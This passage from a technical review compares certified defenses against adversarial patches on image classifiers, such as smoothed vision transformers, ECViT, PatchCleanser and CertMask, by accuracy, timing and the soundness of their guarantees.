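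On other data sets, tall masks can greatly reduce the share of images certified. With six local layers, the 14×2 version certified 70.3% of images on CIFAR-10 but only 33.8% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, although clean accuracy was similar (96.8% and 95.7%). Two masks can hide four of the seven strips, which is probably enough to cover most or all of a digit in the middle of the picture.

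A defender who can accept slower inference can also keep all layers local and use a larger network. Xiang and colleagues built a 14×2 version of ViT-Large with local attention in all 24 layers. It reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second, slightly better than ViT-B with nine local layers at the same speed. It needed 1,203 megabytes of memory, compared with 516 for ViT-B.

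## ImageNet accuracy and cost beside undefended models

The table compares the main configurations of the voting defenses with two undefended networks. The middle columns give certified accuracy against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image (23, 32 and 39 pixels wide), and the last column gives seconds per 1,024 images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
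| Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.1% | None | None | None | 0.67 |
| Undefended ViT-B | 81.8% | None | None | None | 0.95 |
| Levine and Feizi, ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 149.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-S, 19-pixel strips | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 19-pixel strips | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel strips | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |
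| Smoothed ViT-B, 19-pixel strips, stride 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel strips, stride 10 | 72.6% | 41.3% | 36.1% | 30.8% | 5.9 |
| ECViT-B, 37-pixel strips | 78.6% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 37.3% | 40.5 |
| ViP, ViT-B, 37-pixel strips | 75.8% | Not listed | 40.4% | Not listed | Not listed |

Certified accuracy against 2% patches nearly tripled in two years, from 14.0% for Levine and Feizi's defense to 41.7% for ECViT-B. Every configuration in the table still certifies fewer than half of the test images at every patch size.

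Most of the times come from Salman and colleagues, who used an A100 GPU and excluded image loading time. Their strided times are exactly a tenth of the unstrided ones, although 23 strips are slightly more than a tenth of 224, so they probably calculated the strided times instead of measuring them. The resulting error is below 3%.

ECViT-B has a shorter time in the table than the smoothed ViT-B at the same strip width because Chen and colleagues timed it on a faster setup, where one pass of a plain ViT-B over 1,024 images takes about 0.61 seconds instead of 0.95. ECViT-B takes about as long as 66 plain ViT-B passes on the same setup, compared with 62 for the smoothed ViT-B.

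### How close the defended models come

Salman and colleagues conclude that their defense has standard accuracies "on par with regular (non-robust) models" and is only two to five times slower than an ordinary ResNet. The defense can achieve either result, but no single setting achieves both.

With 37-pixel strips, the smoothed ViT-B reaches 73.2% accuracy on unattacked images, 2.9 points below the undefended ResNet-50 and 8.6 points below the undefended ViT-B. The second gap is the better measure of the accuracy lost to certification, because anyone who can run ViT-B on 224 ablations can also run it once on the whole image. The smoothed ViT-B mislabels 26.8% of unattacked images, nearly 50% more than the 18.2% mislabeled by the undefended ViT-B.

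ResNet-50's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. Xiang and colleagues trained it with a newer recipe for their PatchCURE experiments, and it reached 80.1% without additional images, 6.9 points above the smoothed ViT-B.

Large transformers lose the least clean accuracy from smoothing. With 19-pixel strips, accuracy falls by 12.4 points for ViT-B, 16.2 for ViT-S and 19.8 for ViT-T, compared with 17.5 for WRN-101-2, 24.7 for ResNet-50 and 19.1 for ResNet-18. The smallest transformer loses slightly more than the smallest ResNet.

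ECViT-B comes closer to the accuracy of undefended models. It reaches 78.6%, which is above the older ResNet-50, 1.5 points below the newer one and 3.2 points below the undefended ViT-B in the table. ViP reaches 75.8%, which is 7.9 points below an undefended ViT-B that also starts from masked autoencoder weights.

Undefended models have improved since these defenses appeared. *CertMask*, from November 2025, lists 84.8% for an undefended ViT-B and 82.3% for a ResNetV2-50. The smoothed ViT-B is 11.6 points below the undefended ViT-B, and ECViT-B is 6.2 points below it. Better starting weights would probably raise the defended models' accuracy too, as they did for ViP, so not all of this gap is due to the defense. Much larger undefended networks are more accurate still. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already reached about 88.5% in 2020 with a transformer pre-trained on 300 million images.

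The claim about speed is based on 19-pixel strips with a stride of 10. With these settings, the smoothed ViT-B takes 4.7 times as long as an undefended ResNet-50, and the smoothed ViT-S takes 2.1 times as long. But their clean accuracies are 68.3% and 62.2%, 7.8 and 13.9 points below ResNet-50. An undefended ResNet-18, at 69.8%, is more accurate than either. The setting with 73.2% clean accuracy takes 88 times as long as ResNet-50 and 62 times as long as the undefended ViT-B.

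The best compromise uses 37-pixel strips with a stride of 10, a setting that Salman and colleagues list only in an appendix. It is ten times faster than the complete vote, but clean accuracy falls by 0.6 points and certified accuracy against 2% patches falls by 2.1 points. It still takes six times as long as one pass of ViT-B.

The certified figures for both strided settings may be too high. If the strips wrap around the edge of the image, the corrected values against 2% patches are 31.4% with 19-pixel strips and 30.8% with 37-pixel strips.

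### Independent timings

Xiang and colleagues timed the earlier defenses on an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card, in batches of four images, including loading time. They also measured the delay for a single image and estimated how many operations each image needs. For the voting defenses, "robust" means a complete vote and "efficient" means a strided one.

| Model | Clean / certified, 2% patch | Images per second | Delay, one image | Billion operations |
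|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% / none | 191.7 | 7.5 ms | 17.6 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, robust | 73.2% / 38.2% | 0.8 | 1,577 ms | 920.8 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, efficient | 67.3% / 33.0% | 20.5 | 177 ms | 63.3 |
| ECViT-B | 78.6% / 41.7% | 2.25 | 1,594 ms | 920.8 |
| ViP, robust | 75.8% / 40.4% | 0.8 | 1,637 ms | 3,938.4 |
| ViP, efficient | 75.3% / 38.3% | 7.7 | 174 ms | 404.4 |

In these measurements, the robust smoothed ViT-B is about 240 times slower than an undefended ViT-B, compared with 62 times slower in the timings from Salman and colleagues. One would expect a factor of 240 if the network processed all the masked tokens in all 224 ablations.

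The two groups agree on the amount of computation, since the operation count for the robust setting equals that of the 52 ordinary passes expected with token dropping, but they disagree about how much the saved computation shortens the running time.

For a single image, dropping tokens saves almost no time. The delay of 1,577 milliseconds comes from 224 ablations at 7.0 milliseconds each, while an ordinary pass over a complete image takes 7.5 milliseconds. An ablation with a quarter of the tokens therefore takes nearly as long as the whole image. Similarly, ViP needs four times as many operations but takes only 4% longer.

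This is probably because one short ablation leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Each layer also takes a fixed time to start, however few tokens it processes. The program probably did run the ablations one at a time, since the smoothed ViT-B needed 344.5 megabytes of memory and the undefended one 360.6. Salman and colleagues timed batches of 1,024, which keep the processor busy enough that running time depends mainly on the amount of computation.

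In the second test, the robust setting stayed at 0.8 images per second with batches of 4, 8 and 32, although larger batches should have closed the gap. The efficient setting took about 195 milliseconds to process four images and 177 to process one, so the four images evidently shared each pass. Sharing passes in the same way would have let the robust setting process more than two images per second, about the speed of ECViT-B.

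A speed of 0.8 is close to the 0.86 (191.7 divided by 224) that a network keeping every token would reach. Most plausibly, the speed test for the robust setting kept the masked tokens, although the operation count left them out. Xiang and colleagues don't comment on the mismatch.

The operation counts suggest that, with full batches and token dropping, this card could process about 3.7 images per second in the robust setting and about 53 in the efficient one. Both published speeds are therefore below what the method can achieve with many images at once. For a camera that delivers one image at a time, the long delays matter more. Putting all the ablations of one image into a single batch could shorten them, but neither group reports timing this.

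The entry for ViP needs a separate correction. Its 3,938.4 billion operations equal exactly 224 complete passes through the network, but Li and colleagues dropped masked tokens in their own experiments. They had published no code, so Xiang and colleagues wrote their own version, which evidently kept the masked tokens. ViP uses the same network and vote as the smoothed ViT-B, so it should run at the same speed.

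The operation counts also suggest that the strips wrap around the image edge. Xiang and colleagues used the code that Salman and colleagues released. For 19-pixel strips at a stride of 10, a direct count gives about 63 billion operations if the strips wrap around and about 61 billion if they stop at the edge. The published figure is 63.3 billion, which matches wrapping and makes it more likely that the strided certificates need the correction.

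The accuracies for the efficient setting also differ between the two papers. Xiang and colleagues list 67.3% clean and 33.0% certified accuracy, while the original figures are 68.3% and 36.9%. The 33.0% doesn't match the corrected certified accuracy of 31.4% either, and they give no reason for the change.

Accuracy was a bigger obstacle than speed for three older defenses, PatchGuard, BagCert and Clipped BagNet. They limit each feature of a convolutional network to a small region of the image. They ran at 177 to 182 images per second, but their clean accuracies were between 45.3% and 54.6%, and none certified more than 26.0% of images against 2% patches.

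*Filtered-ViT* tests the smoothed ViT's accuracy more recently, but its figures are hard to use. It places one to four patches in the corners of ImageNet images and reports robust accuracy of 43.8% with one 1% patch and 31.2% with four. Clean accuracy also falls from 77.8% to 63.3% across these tests, although it should not depend on the number of patches because clean images have none. The paper also defines clean accuracy as the share of an image's ablations that the network labels correctly, instead of the share of images.

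### What undefended transformers lose under attack

An undefended model has no certified accuracy, so its robustness can only be measured by attacking it. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on ViT-B and DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features without labels. They used 40×40 patches, which cover 3.2% of the image, and 50×50 patches, which cover 5%. The original Adversarial Patch method trains one pattern to work on many images and at many positions. LaVAN produces visible noise that need not overlap the object, and GDPA creates patches with a generative method.

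| Attack | ViT-B, 40×40 | ViT-B, 50×50 | DINOv2, 40×40 | DINOv2, 50×50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5% | 80.5% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial Patch | 3.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| LaVAN | 7.4% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 4.1% |
| GDPA | 31.9% | 12.9% | 37.6% | 18.7% |

These figures are only upper bounds. The smoothed ViT-B, by contrast, guarantees 34.3% accuracy against every 39×39 patch. The undefended ViT-B kept less than that under each of the three attacks, which used a patch one pixel wider. DINOv2 did slightly better than ViT-B throughout, but its newer pre-training was far from a substitute for a defense.

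The paper's tables contain some errors, including a top-five accuracy of 100.3%. Its results for two, three and four patches also repeat the GDPA figures for one patch. The single-patch results are more credible because they agree with other measurements. In the *MRCert* experiments, 16-pixel patches alone reduced an undefended transformer's accuracy to 14.6%.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested a more realistic attack, using patches that resemble natural images and are creased like clothing. They fine-tuned four ViT-B models to tell people from other objects, then measured how often a patch made the model miss a person. The rate was 40.0% for a model pre-trained on the large ImageNet-21k, 66.4% for one pre-trained on standard ImageNet, 65.2% for DINOv3 and 99.97% for the original DINO.

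Cools and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied pre-training data makes a model more resistant. They tested only four models, which is too few to establish this, especially since they optimized the patches for different numbers of steps. Their rates are also weak evidence about 2% patches, because their patches measured 30% to 60% of the image size.

### Stronger and faster defenses in 2026

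Voting over column ablations is no longer the strongest or the fastest certified defense. Xiang and colleagues measured 82.5% clean accuracy and 61.1% certified accuracy against 2% patches for PatchCleanser with ViT-B, at 2.1 images per second. A faster version with fewer masks reached 82.0% and 55.1% at 12.5 images per second. PatchCURE's one-pass version with 16-pixel strips beats every smoothed ViT setting on clean accuracy, certified accuracy and speed. ECViT-B is slightly better than it, but only in clean accuracy. *CertMask* reports the highest figures, with 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy, compared with 83.9% and 62.1% for PatchCleanser using the same architecture.

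Both the speed claim and the proof in *CertMask* need caution. The method classifies many copies of the image, each with one mask, and at least six of the masks fully cover any possible patch. *CertMask* describes this as faster than PatchCleanser because it uses one round of masks instead of two, but it reports no running times. Its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks per image for a 2% patch, while PatchCleanser's most accurate version needs the equivalent of about 69 ordinary passes by operation count.

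A larger problem is that *CertMask* proves that its masks cover the patch often enough, but its theorems don't address whether the final decision is safe. When the predictions disagree, the defense returns a class that appears exactly six times, if there is one, and otherwise the majority class. Suppose that a patch turns 700 of the 1,176 predictions into one wrong class and leaves the other 476 correct. Neither class appears exactly six times, so the defense returns the wrong class. PatchCleanser tests pairs of masks to rule out failures of this kind. *CertMask* has no proof that rules them out, so the 75.5% isn't a guaranteed lower bound like the other certified figures.

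### What certified accuracy tells an operator

A certified accuracy of 38.2% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack for one labeled test set, one patch size and one patch per image. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. A much larger source of uncertainty is whether images in deployment resemble the test images.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows that certified accuracy on ImageNet can be a poor guide to certified accuracy on other images. It applies PatchCleanser to photographs of German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, the defense certified 4.8% of test images for ResNet-50 and 1.7% for a wide convolutional network. Training on masked images raised these figures to 60.0% and 53.5%. An operator therefore has to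 measure certified accuracy again with the network to be deployed and images from its application.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and it can be far below the accuracy under a particular attack. In the same experiment, the wide network with the original defense had a certified accuracy of 1.7% but classified 72.8% of images correctly under a real adversarial patch. That attack was weak because it was designed against the undefended model, not the defense. The undefended network did slightly better, at 76.1%, because the masks lowered the accuracy of a network that had not been trained on them.

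Accuracy under a known attack and certified accuracy are not interchangeable, although papers sometimes compare them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare their defense's 78.8% accuracy under the Adversarial Patch attack with the smoothed ViT-B's 39% certified accuracy. When they designed an attack specifically against their defense, its accuracy fell by up to 15 points from the clean baseline.

Whether a defense improves average accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a share q of incoming images contain a 2% patch, and that every attack on an undefended ViT-B succeeds. That model then labels 81.8% × (1 − q) of all images correctly. The smoothed ViT-B with 37-pixel strips labels at least

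73.2% × (1 − q) + 38.2% × q

correctly. The defended model is certain to be ahead once q exceeds about 18%. For ECViT-B the threshold is about 7%. For PatchCleanser, compared with the 83.7% of the undefended ViT-B in the PatchCURE experiments, it is about 2%. The real thresholds may be lower, because a defended model can resist attacks without a certificate, or higher if some attacks on the undefended model fail.

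This calculation assumes that attacks are spread evenly across images. An attacker who can choose will pick images without a certificate, and at a certified accuracy of 38.2% there are many. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure where one misread sign can cause an accident. An operator there needs to know which individual labels to trust, and the margin test on received images can identify some of them.

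The patch size is also an assumption about conditions outside the test set. A 32-pixel patch is one seventh as wide as the network's input. The same sticker can appear narrower than that when the camera is far away, and wider when the camera is close or software crops the picture tightly around the object. An operator has to base the patch size on the largest share of the input that a sticker could plausibly fill.

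Some operators can accept an alarm in place of a correct label, for example when a person can take over. Certified detection guarantees that a patch can't change the label without raising an alarm, which is easier to achieve than guaranteeing a correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* reports certified detection accuracies on ImageNet of 70.1% with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet, against patches covering 2% of the image. In the PatchCURE experiments, a one-pass detector reached 64.7% at 196.8 images per second, and ViP's detector reached 74.6% at 2.5 images per second. An attacker can still stop such a system from working with a patch that only triggers alarms.
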